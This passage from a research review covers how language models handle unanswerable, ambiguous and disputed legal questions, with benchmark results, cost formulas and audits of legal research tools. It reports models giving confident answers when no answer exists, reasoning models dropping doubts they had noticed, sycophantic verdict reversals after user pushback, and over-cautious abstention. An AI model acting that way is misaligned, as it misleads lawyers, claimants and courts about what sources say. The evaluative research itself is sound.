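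These percentages are rough, because the contract contradicted only 13 of the 93 statements and did not mention 42. Zhang and colleagues asked about each statement twelve times. Jev gave the same wrong label every time for 17 statements, so repeating the question would not have exposed those errors. The contract did not mention 13 of those 17, but Jev labeled eight as contradicted and five as supported.

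Summaries can go wrong in the same way. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave five models sets of two to ten news articles or conversations and asked them to summarize what the documents said about a particular subtopic. In 250 cases, the subtopic fitted the general theme, but none of the documents discussed it. The prompt told the models to write "No insights found" if there was nothing relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway about 79% of the time, and GPT-4o did so up to 44% of the time. The models abstained less often as the number of documents grew. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but a lawyer who asks a model what ten opinions say about a point none of them reached could likewise get a summary instead of being told there is nothing relevant.

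### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of abstention. It combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer, and others leave out a necessary fact. For example, a user says a vet prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't say what the dog weighs. A model passes if it asks for the weight, explains what is missing or says it doesn't know.

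Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. They also tested reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They compared two of these, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even on maths and science, the subjects such training is meant to help with. When a maths problem lacked a necessary fact, they often made one up.

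As s1.1's reasoning allowance grew from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), it got more answerable problems right, but it got no better at declining to answer unanswerable ones in one set of maths problems and got worse in another. The models' reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models can internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it. Similarly, Gemini could usually identify clinical hedges when asked but often dropped them from its own writing.

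The main comparison covers only two open models from early 2025, and changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. But Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a larger group of open models, from six families and with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, they report that the gap between answering and abstaining was larger in the reasoning versions than in the ordinary ones, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing.

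Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that the reasoning models abstained less accurately than 83 people who answered a sample of the same questions. The people had an easier task, since they saw examples first and could click a button marked "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to raise the problem themselves. Neither study provides much evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

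### A missing holding

CaseHOLD always includes the right holding among its five options. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir replaced the right holding in a random 1,670 of the 5,314 test items with the most similar holding from another item, using the same similarity measure that had produced the original wrong options. Demir also gave every test item a sixth option, which states that none of the listed holdings is the one the case is being cited for.

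In one altered item, a court declines to introduce a remedy that looks better for the appellant only in hindsight, and then cites a precedent. The substitute holding is about claims nobody raised in time and remedies nobody pursued in time. All six text-generating models chose that holding, while three of the four decision models correctly chose "none".

The table shows the results for all ten models. Wrong picks are given as a percentage of the 1,670 items in which the correct holding is missing, and false abstentions as a percentage of the other 3,644.

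| Model | Type | Overall accuracy | Wrong picks | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 63.9 | 30.1 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text | 78.4 | 37.8 | 4.2 |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 73.6 | 41.0 | 9.5 |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 73.1 | 56.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 58.2 | 60.8 | 9.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Text | 60.8 | 61.6 | 7.0 |
| Mistral Small | Text | 57.0 | 65.1 | 7.7 |
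| GPT-6 Luna | Text | 62.1 | 67.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Text | 56.5 | 81.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | Text | 50.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 |

The text-generating models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the items that had no right one. Jev did so in only 30%, but it also abstained on 26% of the items whose right holding was listed. Abstaining more often protects a user less than it seems to, because when the right holding was listed and Jev answered, it was wrong more often than Gemini. Demir's figures imply that Jev chose a wrong holding on about 18% of all items and Gemini on about 19%.

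Jev's caution also varies. On ContractNLI, a slightly earlier version of Jev was much worse than Claude Sonnet 5 at noticing that a contract didn't address a point.

Some differences between models reflect how readily they abstain rather than how well they detect a missing answer. A decision model gives a probability for "none", so a user can choose how high that probability must be before the model abstains. At its default setting, pplx-decider detected fewer than half of the missing holdings. If a user lowered the threshold until it falsely abstained as often as Gemini, it would detect 58%, close to Gemini's 62%. Text-generating models offer no such control unless they state their confidence, which can be very misleading. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna's average stated confidence in its wrong picks was 91%.

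These results apply mostly to cheaper models. Each text-generating model ran at its lowest reasoning setting above none, except GPT-4o mini, which has no such setting. All of the text-generating models could reply only with the letter of an option or "NONE". A leading model with more time to reason might do better, though the AbstentionBench results are a reason not to assume so.

As in the original CaseHOLD, the model doesn't see the cited opinion. If the substitute holding happens to suit the later judge's argument, nothing in the passage shows that it is wrong, and a careful lawyer might choose it too. Demir reports no human scores, so it is hard to say how low the rate of wrong picks could go.

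### The same test in other subjects

Gemini 3.8 Flash did much better than on CaseHOLD when the text contained everything it needed. Eltahir and colleagues took multiple-choice questions about long passages and deleted the right answer from two in every five. With "none of these" printed as an option, Gemini wrongly answered 10% of the questions without a right answer, compared with 38% on CaseHOLD. It also chose "none of these" more often when the right answer was present (18% against 4%), so it was partly more cautious.

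Error rates depended heavily on how the options were presented. When "none" was printed as an option, error rates ranged from 10% to 56% across the eleven models that Eltahir and colleagues tested. In another version, five questions shared one long list of options, and the instructions allowed "none" but the list didn't include it. Error rates then ranged from 17% to nearly 100%.

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a model that can solve a problem should be able to check whether its answer is among the options. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answers from the options for 1,118 maths problems and told the models they would lose a point for a wrong choice. GPT-5 still chose one of the remaining options in 11.6% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 20.7%. Inability to solve the problems explains little of this, since the rates were still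 10.2% and 19.4% on problems that each model had solved in every earlier run.

Changing the penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference, but explicit instructions helped. When Kim and Jung told Gemini 3.0 Flash to abstain if no listed option was valid, its rate on problems it had reliably solved fell from 31% to 9%. With only a warning about penalties, the model has to work out for itself that the list may be faulty.

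Models show the same weakness on medical questions. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the right answer with "none of the above" in 2,382 questions, and 21 of 23 models became less accurate. Jev chose "none of the above" on only about 70% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

### What a wrong citation costs

A lawyer who files a wrong citation may face sanctions, while a needless check costs a few minutes. Accuracy treats the two errors as equal, and so it rewards a model for guessing. Demir instead scores a system with the formula

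cost = *k* × wrong citations + reviews

where a review is an item that the system flags for a person although the right holding was on the list, and *k* is how many times worse a wrong citation is than a review.

Demir used the formula to judge a simple safeguard that accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider independently chooses the same option, and otherwise sends the item to a person. The table gives the results per 100 items, from the 70% of the test not used for tuning.

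| System | Wrong citations | Reviews | Cost at *k* = 1 | Cost at *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 18.4 | 3.0 | 21.4 | 95.0 |
| Gemini with pplx-decider's agreement | 9.4 | 12.7 | 22.1 | 59.7 |

If a wrong citation is five times as bad as a review (*k* = 5), the weighted total for Gemini alone is 5 × 18.4 + 3.0 = 95.0. The safeguard prevents 9.0 wrong citations and adds 9.7 reviews, so it is worth using if a wrong citation is more than about 1.08 times as bad as a review. Almost any lawyer would consider it far worse than that. The second model adds only about 1% to computing costs, and the share of correct answers hardly changes.

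The formula slightly overstates the safeguard's benefit, because it assigns no penalty when the system flags an item that really has no right holding, although a person may still spend time on it. The benefit also depends on how often the right holding is missing, which Demir set at 31%. The value of *k* is a guess, since Demir knows of no study that estimates it for legal research, and it surely differs between a first draft and an appeal brief. At *k* = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models cut wrong citations to about 2% or less, but it sent more than half of the items to a person, so the system may not save a lawyer much work.

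Many firms can't send client documents to an outside company, so Demir also tried to reproduce Jev's behaviour in a model that a firm could run on its own computer. The method, distillation, trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Demir fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 CaseHOLD items, giving it Jev's probabilities for each option but not the right answers. For comparison, Demir trained another copy on the right answers.

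| Model | Overall accuracy | Wrong picks | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning | 43.6 | 21.8 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8 | 31.2 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on the right answers | 74.9 | 38.1 | 7.2 |
| Jev | 63.9 | 30.1 | 26.2 |

Training Qwen took about 90 minutes on one graphics card. Before training, Qwen abstained on most items whether or not the right holding was there, so its low rate of wrong picks was little evidence that it could tell when the holding was missing. Afterwards it behaved almost exactly like Jev but was better calibrated. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 50 percentage points to 2.5, compared with 5.6 for Jev.

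The copy also inherited Jev's excessive caution. The version trained on the right answers picked wrongly more often when the holding was missing, but was more accurate when it was present. Overall, each version gave a wrong citation on about 20% of items. By Demir's formula, the copy trained on Jev would be preferable only if a wrong citation were more than roughly 14 times as bad as a needless review. Distillation is therefore most useful when there are no right answers to train on. CaseHOLD includes them, but a firm's own files usually would not.

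### Benefits claims with missing facts

The facts given to a model can also be incomplete. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this with unemployment benefits in Colorado, with access to the state's training material for adjudicators. Suppose a worker quits after her employer cuts her pay from $35 to $25 an hour. Under the rules, the decision depends on whether the cut was unreasonable and whether she objected to it. If the file doesn't show whether she objected, the adjudicator has to find out before deciding.

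Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions on Colorado's rules, most of them about individual claims. In 56% of the questions, they left out one to four facts that the decision needed, so that the right answer was "inconclusive". They gave four systems the relevant statutes and official guidance for each question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with a standard prompt, and with a longer one that told the systems not to assume unstated facts and to answer "inconclusive" if something critical was missing.

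| System | Complete, standard prompt | Incomplete, standard prompt | Complete, longer prompt | Incomplete, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 8 | 90 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 | 15 | 88 | 65 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85 | 30 | 68 | 90 |
| NotebookLM | 90 | 8 | – | – |

With the standard prompt, the systems recognised only 15% of incomplete cases on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. A real claimant would have lost income because information was missing from the file.

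That 15% is a harsh measure, because the standard prompt asked for a "clear determination" and did not mention that a case might be inconclusive. An assistant that follows instructions will tend to give a determination. The longer prompt is a fairer test of whether the models can recognise a gap. With it, GPT 5.2 recognised 90% of the gaps, but it also began to withhold decisions in complete cases, where its accuracy fell from 85% to 68%.

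Afane and colleagues also combined the longer prompt with techniques for making a model reason more carefully. When GPT 5.2 had to reason step by step, its accuracy on complete cases rose to 87%, but it recognised only 57% of the incomplete ones. This result comes from only one model and one set of cases, but it fits AbstentionBench's finding that reasoning improves models' answers and makes them worse at abstaining.

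The remedy that Afane and colleagues propose, called SPEC, makes the model look for gaps before it may decide. It splits the work into steps:

1. The system retrieves the passages of the statutes, case law and guidance that apply to the claim.
2. One instance of the model turns them into a checklist of requirements, without assessing the claim.
3. Another instance compares the checklist with the facts. It either quotes the fact that satisfies a requirement or marks the requirement as unaddressed.
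4. A supervising instance reviews these judgments and decides whether any remaining gap could change the outcome.
5. If there is such a gap, the system answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts that the adjudicator needs. Otherwise it decides the claim.

Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, SPEC got 89% of the complete cases and 89% of the incomplete cases right. Separating the tasks seems to matter, since a single instance that did the checklist, the comparison and the review together recognised 75% of the incomplete cases. SPEC needs more computing than a single prompt. The same team wrote the cases and designed SPEC, so a test on real claims would be more convincing. Afane and colleagues acknowledge that real files contain contradictory accounts and facts of doubtful relevance. A checklist may handle those less well than a fact that has been cleanly removed.

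The right response to missing information also depends on who is deciding. A benefits adjudicator can call the employer to ask, but a judge at the end of a trial usually has to apply the burden of proof, so "inconclusive" would be the wrong answer.

### An absent answer and a reserved question

A model that can notice an absent answer may still misread a question that the author left open on purpose. Hale's judges never mentioned faxes. They did mention unopened emails, and wrote that they would not decide whether one would satisfy the clause. The court answered neither question, but a lawyer would want to know the difference. Their statement about emails shows that the judges saw the issue and chose not to settle it, so neither side can argue that they settled it by implication. Their silence about faxes shows much less, since they may never have considered the question.

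Silence and an explicit reservation call for different kinds of evidence. A model has to search an entire opinion before it can report that the opinion doesn't mention faxes. It can report that the court reserved the question of unopened emails by finding one sentence and describing it correctly.

AbstentionBench has no category for questions about what a court decided when the court left the point open. It calls a context underspecified if more information would make the question answerable, and an answer unknown if people have no agreed answer and further details wouldn't supply one. The first category doesn't fit because more facts about Hale's email would not reveal a ruling that the judges declined to make. The second may fit the legal question of whether an unopened email is valid notice, but it doesn't fit a user's question about what the court decided. That question has a complete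 and certain answer, which is that the court expressly left the point open.

ContractNLI uses one label, "not mentioned", for any statement that a contract neither supports nor contradicts. The label therefore covers both questions the contract doesn't address and questions it expressly leaves open. For example, one contract might not mention who pays for repairs, while another leaves the matter for the parties to settle later. The statement that the tenant pays for repairs gets the same label for both, so a model isn't penalized for failing to tell the contracts apart.

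Researchers could test whether a model can tell what a court decided from what it left open by giving it three versions of the same opinion. In the first, the judges rule against a tenant because an unopened email is not enough. In the second, they explicitly leave open whether it is enough, and in the third, they don't mention the question. A model that reads well should give a different answer for each version. The most informative mistake would be to treat the judges' refusal to decide as a ruling against the tenant.

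## Experiments with ambiguous and disputed questions

When a question has more than one defensible answer, language models usually give one and don't mention the others. The answer can change if someone repeats the question, rewords it or reverses the order of the arguments, although the largest recent models change their answers less than small ones do. Most of the experiments use questions that lawyers or ordinary readers dispute, and very few use wording that authors left open on purpose.

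A question can be open for several reasons, and the right reply depends on the reason.

| What is open | Example | What a good answer would contain |
|---|---|---|
| The user's question | "Did Hale win?" (she lost at trial and won on appeal) | Both results, or a question about which court the user means |
| The wording of the source | "must make its purpose clear" | Both readings, and the fact that the judges chose neither |
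| The law | Whether an unopened email is written notice | The arguments on each side, and the fact that no court has ruled |
| The balance between sources | Two courts read the same clause differently | Both rulings, and which court made each |

Researchers call several of these "ambiguity", so a finding about users' questions can easily pass for a finding about sources.

### Split decisions, asked twenty times

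*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, changing the names and giving no hint of who had won. Three other models then chose which party should prevail. Each answered every question 20 times at temperature 0, which should make answers as repeatable as possible.

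Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave inconsistent answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 50.4%. A question counted as unstable for a model if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest. For GPT-4o and Gemini, nearly all the answers agreed on a disproportionate number of the unstable questions, so these models were steadier than the percentages suggest. On a subset of 50 questions, o1 was unstable on 28%, although its temperature was fixed at 1.

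A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. In one case about commercial speech, the models upheld a restriction when they judged it no broader than the state's interest required, and struck it down when they judged it too broad. Someone who read only one of these answers could not tell from it that another run might favour the other side.

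Stability isn't evidence that an answer is right. Claude was by far the most stable model, but it agreed with the court only 52.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for GPT-4o and 46.4% for Gemini. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme consider Claude and GPT-4o slightly better than chance, but their margins of error treat 10,000 answers as independent when they come from only 500 questions. With a margin based on 500 questions, about four percentage points, none of the three models clearly differs from chance. Such results are understandable because the questions had divided the judges.

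Instability is also a poor warning sign, because the models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 questions, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The overlap should have been larger if instability reflected how open the legal question was. Every question was hard, though, so the experiment can't show whether models are steadier on easy ones.

Such instability would be harder to excuse in a summary of the published decision. However close the case was, the summary should always state who won and identify the dissent as a dissent.

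### How far argument moves the answer

A judge should be open to a good argument without simply siding with the better advocate. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested whether language models do this, using 15 split appellate decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. Another 20 model set-ups acted as judges, some using the same model with different reasoning settings. In each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal issue and one argument for each side, written by different advocates.

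Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would win about half of its trials if advocacy made no difference. Any departure from 50% measures persuasion. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In each judge's most one-sided pairing, that rate ranged across judges from 63% to just over 90%.

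The table shows five of the judges. The last two columns come from a separate trial, in which the model first decided the case unaided and then read an argument for the opposite side. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's wins, most one-sided pairing | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Verdict changed by a one-sided argument | The same, with the model's first answer in the conversation |
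|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67 | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 18 | 11 | 55 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 90 | 16 | 76 | 59 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63 | 58 | 82 | 77 |

(Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro during the study, so its last three figures are for Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed 58% of GPT-5-nano's verdicts, so it was probably choosing almost at random. Random choice gives every advocate about half the wins, which makes GPT-5-nano look like the hardest judge to persuade in the first column. Suttle and Lillis ran the other trials because this measure can't distinguish a judge with firm views from one that can't tell a good argument from a bad one.

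Claude rarely changed its verdict when the opposing argument came in a fresh prompt, but it did so more than half the time when the argument came as a reply to its own first answer. The other three Claude set-ups behaved similarly. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. These results are the most relevant to ordinary use, because a lawyer who disputes a chatbot's answer is also replying to its first answer.

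Some persuasion is desirable, because a better argument should win more often. In all eight match-ups, an advocate given the arguments from the real case won more often than a copy of itself without them. The effect was small, but it suggests that legal content influenced the judges. The effect of order is harder to justify, because order has no legal significance. Even for the best judges, order changed the result in about one trial in nine. The experiment used only 15 cases, so all of these rates could change with a different selection.

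### Models and surveys of readers

Courts often interpret a contract or statute by asking what its words mean to ordinary speakers, and some judges have asked a chatbot. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) compared 15 models' answers with a survey of more than 1,300 Americans about 138 insurance claims. In one claim, a policy covers damage to "car accessories", and the driver's GPS device breaks in an accident. People could say that the claim was covered, that it wasn't, or that they couldn't decide, but the models had to choose yes or no.

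The researchers put each claim to each model in nine ways, such as by reversing "yes or no" or by asking whether the model agreed that the driver was covered. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim, only nine produced the same judgment every time.

That count is stricter than it sounds. One version asks whether the model *disagrees* that the driver is *not* covered, which confuses people too, and the survey didn't give its human respondents the nine versions. The models also include GPT-2, from 2019, and several never trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 gave the same judgment in at least seven of the nine versions for 125 of the 138 claims.

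GPT-4 also came closest to the survey results. With the plain yes-or-no question, its probabilities predicted the majority's view on 83% of the claims, though the researchers had used the same survey to set the cut-off. Always answering "covered" would have scored 61%. GPT-4 strongly favoured the minority view on some of the claims it got wrong. In one, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint and the tub cracks, but the policy covers only a flow of water from "an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, while only 17% of people thought the claim was covered.

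Legal standards such as "reasonable" have no single correct value. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 models for numbers in 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs. About half of the people gave a reasonable figure and the rest gave an ideal one. The models answered each question 20 times and gave only reasonable figures.

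The models' answers broadly tracked the human answers but varied less, and the models sometimes treated a variable standard as a fixed rule. They also leaned towards the government and corporations, and their answers were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues present these as initial findings that need more research.

Part of the uniformity comes from asking one model 20 times, which is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking 20 people. But users face the same problem, because they usually consult one model. A tenant who gets the same number of hours every time could mistake a common view for a legal rule.

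### The dispute over models as interpreters

In a 2024 article, Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argued that models can already interpret many contracts well enough to help courts. That year Judge Kevin Newsom, of a US federal appeals court, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He thought models were useful for this mainly because they are trained on an enormous range of writing, from novels to gossip, and so may predict how ordinary people use words. Supporters add that models cost little to use and that the usual methods are hardly neutral, since a judge has to choose which dictionary to consult. In a later case, Newsom described models more modestly, as an aid alongside dictionaries.

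Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) reply in *Generative Misinterpretation* (*Harvard Journal on Legislation*) that the published results are brittle. They reran one of Arbel and Hoffman's examples, a prenuptial agreement that counted the marriage as lasting until either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted.

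Arbel and Hoffman examined the probabilities that an OpenAI model gave to the possible next words in its answer. The model gave "second" more than 100 times the probability of "first", but a later version gave "first" more than twice the probability of "second". The later version's probabilities also depended on the wording of the answer. "First" was twice as likely as "second" in "the ___ filing", but "second" was five times as likely as "first" in "the date of the ___ filing". When Grimmelman and colleagues made the question multiple choice, the model almost always chose option A, whichever filing that was.

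They also repeated Newsom's trampoline questions with GPT-3.5 and got the opposite answer. Newsom had first asked for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and the chance wording of the model's definition influenced its answer about the trampoline. If the definition ended with "other features", the model was three times as likely to say the trampoline was landscaping as to say it wasn't.

These demonstrations use old models, mainly GPT-3.5 and Claude 3. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less sensitive to the order of the options and often declined to pick one, which may be the best response to a clause with two plausible readings. But how often they declined depended on the spouses' names. They did so about 80% of the time when Mark was paying Jennie, and 50% when Jennie was paying Mark. Suttle and Lillis's results suggest that models have become less brittle, though the order of the arguments still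 changed 11% to 18% of the verdicts from large closed models of late 2025 and early 2026.

Grimmelman and colleagues also object that consistent answers might still measure the wrong thing. The probability a model assigns to the word "second" in one sentence isn't the share of English speakers who think the second filing counts. Calibrating a model requires an outside benchmark, which they argue legal interpretation doesn't supply.

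*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tries to meet this objection by choosing a task with an agreed goal. When a contract doesn't cover a point, the goal is to find the term the parties would have written, and the article reports that models can do this. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing in interpretation can be checked, but it doesn't settle the trampoline case, where people dispute the meaning of a word the parties did write. Filling gaps is also a judge's job, and a model asked to summarize a contract would misreport it by supplying the missing term, however sensible the term is.

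*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a problem that would remain even if a model were perfectly reliable. Newsom's question assumes that "landscaping" has one correct ordinary meaning, but the word can refer to reshaping land for its looks, maintaining plants or modifying an outdoor space more generally. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people would call the trampoline landscaping. If a model always answered yes, its answers would be consistent and match the majority, but they would hide the disagreement that brought the case to court.

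On this evidence, a good model's answer is a reasonable first guess at what most readers think. It is least reliable when readers are closely divided, which is when a judge would most want help.

### Ambiguity in the user's question

A model can notice an ambiguity and still not mention it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who was the president?", for example, doesn't specify a year. When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the researchers just asked the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of them directly. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only on about 5% of the ambiguous questions or fewer. Giving the models relevant passages made them ask even less.

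The pattern resembles the loss of hedges in clinical notes, but the evidence that the models recognized ambiguity is fairly weak, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, getting about 90% of the clear questions right but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. The newest models in the study were GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, so the rates may be different for later models.

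Su and Cardie may overstate how often models fail to show that a question is ambiguous. They recorded whether a response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question, so a response that set out both readings and answered each would presumably count as a direct answer. Some of the questions also may not have needed clarifying. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers conflict. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta can't both be right under one reading. "Where is the Colosseum?" isn't, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct. Lee and colleagues relabelled 1,679 questions from the collection Su and Cardie used, and found 206 that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous even though their answers were compatible.

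Asking users for clarification helps when their own question is ambiguous, but not when the source is, since no tenant can tell the model what Hale's judges meant by "clear". Su and Cardie's results are therefore only indirect evidence about how models treat ambiguous documents. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) tested ambiguity in the text itself. Models of that time were poor at recognising when different readings of a sentence change what follows from it.

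### Documents that disagree

Sometimes each document is clear, but the documents conflict with each other. In September 2025, the search engine Perplexity answered the question "Should we all get vaccinated?" with a plain yes, though some documents it had retrieved described exceptions, such as severe allergies. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. A model splits a response into separate claims, then labels whether each document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. The main score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. On 2,293 test items with known labels, the method detected such conflicts with 93% accuracy.

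Liu and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B write three-paragraph reports from documents that disagreed on 100 contested topics. Between 51% and 54% of the claims in the reports were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts lowered this share by less than two percentage points. More detailed rules, which told the models to attribute information to its source, raised Qwen3's share from 54% to 56%.

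These figures may include faithful descriptions of disagreements, so they don't show that half the claims misled anyone. For example, if a report says that one document recommends a vaccine for everyone and another advises against it for people with severe allergies, the method may split that sentence into two claims and count both as conflicts. Liu and colleagues suggest this is one reason the detailed rules didn't help. A court case summary that carefully attributed each party's claims could get a bad score for the same reason.

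The conflicts were also lopsided, with GPT-5.4 Mini mostly siding with the majority. Liu and colleagues' second score measures what share of the documents with a view on a claim contradict it, averaged over all claims. The model's score was only about 15%. Since about half its claims had conflicts, on average no more than about 28% of those documents contradicted a conflicted claim.

Following the majority is risky when documents differ in authority. In another experiment, models answered questions from a test of common misconceptions and then reconsidered after seeing which documents conflicted. Accuracy rose by one to four percentage points, but one model changed a correct answer about chewing gum in Singapore to a wrong one because most of the retrieved pages were wrong. The method gives every document equal weight, so ten blog posts about a court decision could count for more than the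 decision itself.

### Wording left open on purpose

The closest approach to a test of deliberately open wording is a way of measuring ambiguity. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, define the ambiguity of a rule by how much readers disagree when they apply it to particular cases. For each case, readers say whether the rule permits it and whether the rule prohibits it. If *p* is the average judgment that the rule permits the case, from 0 to 1, the disagreement is

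disagreement = 4*p*(1 − *p*)

and the rule's score is the average over all the cases.

Sentence (7) in Hale's case requires a tenant to make the purpose of an email clear. A tenant might announce the notice in the body of the email but leave the subject line blank. If half the readers think this is enough, *p* is 0.5 and the disagreement is 1, the maximum. If nine in ten think so, *p* is 0.9 and the disagreement is 0.36.

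Dong and colleagues also automated the method. One model invents difficult cases and a varied set of readers, and another answers as each reader would. The automated scores correlated with disagreement among people about 20 university speech policies. They also identified rules that were written to sound decisive but still divided readers. Models missed these rules when asked to rate ambiguity directly, so simulating disagreement may detect ambiguity better than asking a model whether a text is clear.

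The study also casts some doubt on the idea that ambiguity helps people agree. In two large public discussions, more ambiguous statements did not win broader support. They seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. But people reacting to statements in a public discussion, unlike legislators or diplomats, don't need a text they can all sign.

The measure can't identify a reserved question. Hale's judges neither accepted nor rejected unopened emails, so every careful reader would answer no both when asked whether the judges accepted them and when asked whether they rejected them. This sets *p* at 0.5 and the disagreement at 1. Sentence (6) would therefore get the highest possible ambiguity score, even though the judges clearly left the point open.

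*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) used Llama 3.3 to look for vague terms, loopholes and contradictions in 20 Greek laws. The model flagged 312 passages, while a pattern-matching program flagged 214. A count like this can't show whether the drafters were careless or deliberately left a passage ambiguous as a compromise.

A brief search of preprints in December 2026 found no experiment on whether models recognise treaty wording that negotiators left ambiguous on purpose. The search didn't cover law journals or the wider web. None of the experiments above tests reserved questions either. Researchers could build a test of deliberate ambiguity from negotiating records, which sometimes show that delegates accepted a phrase because each side could interpret it differently. UN Security Council Resolution 242 would probably be a poor choice, because models will have been trained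 on a great deal of writing about the missing "the" before "territories".

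## Audits and court records of tools in use

Many people take questions about the law or the news to finished products that search for documents, pick out passages and write an answer with links. Auditors of these products have found many of the same mistakes that researchers found in models. The products reversed holdings, attributed litigants' arguments to courts, and repeated politicians' claims as fact. Court records show that misdescribed cases also reach judges, but not how often. The most detailed audit of legal products dates from the spring of 2024, so its percentages are a poor guide to the products lawyers use now.

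### A test of three legal research tools

In 2024 LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, were both selling chatbots built on retrieval-augmented generation. These programs search a database for relevant documents, then give them to a language model along with the user's question. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said the method cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

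In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) checked these claims with 202 queries. They registered the queries before running them, so they couldn't pick the ones on which the tools failed. Eighty were general research questions, including some about what a case held. Seventy were about law that differs between courts or had recently changed, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise. One false-premise query was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight on its way to someone's solar panels.

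The researchers put the queries to Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in May. (Thomson Reuters owns both Practical Law and Westlaw.) They graded every answer by hand in two steps:

1. An answer is correct if it is relevant and contains nothing false, even if it covers only part of the question. A single false statement makes it incorrect.
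2. A correct answer is grounded if the documents it cites support its main points, misgrounded if they don't, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

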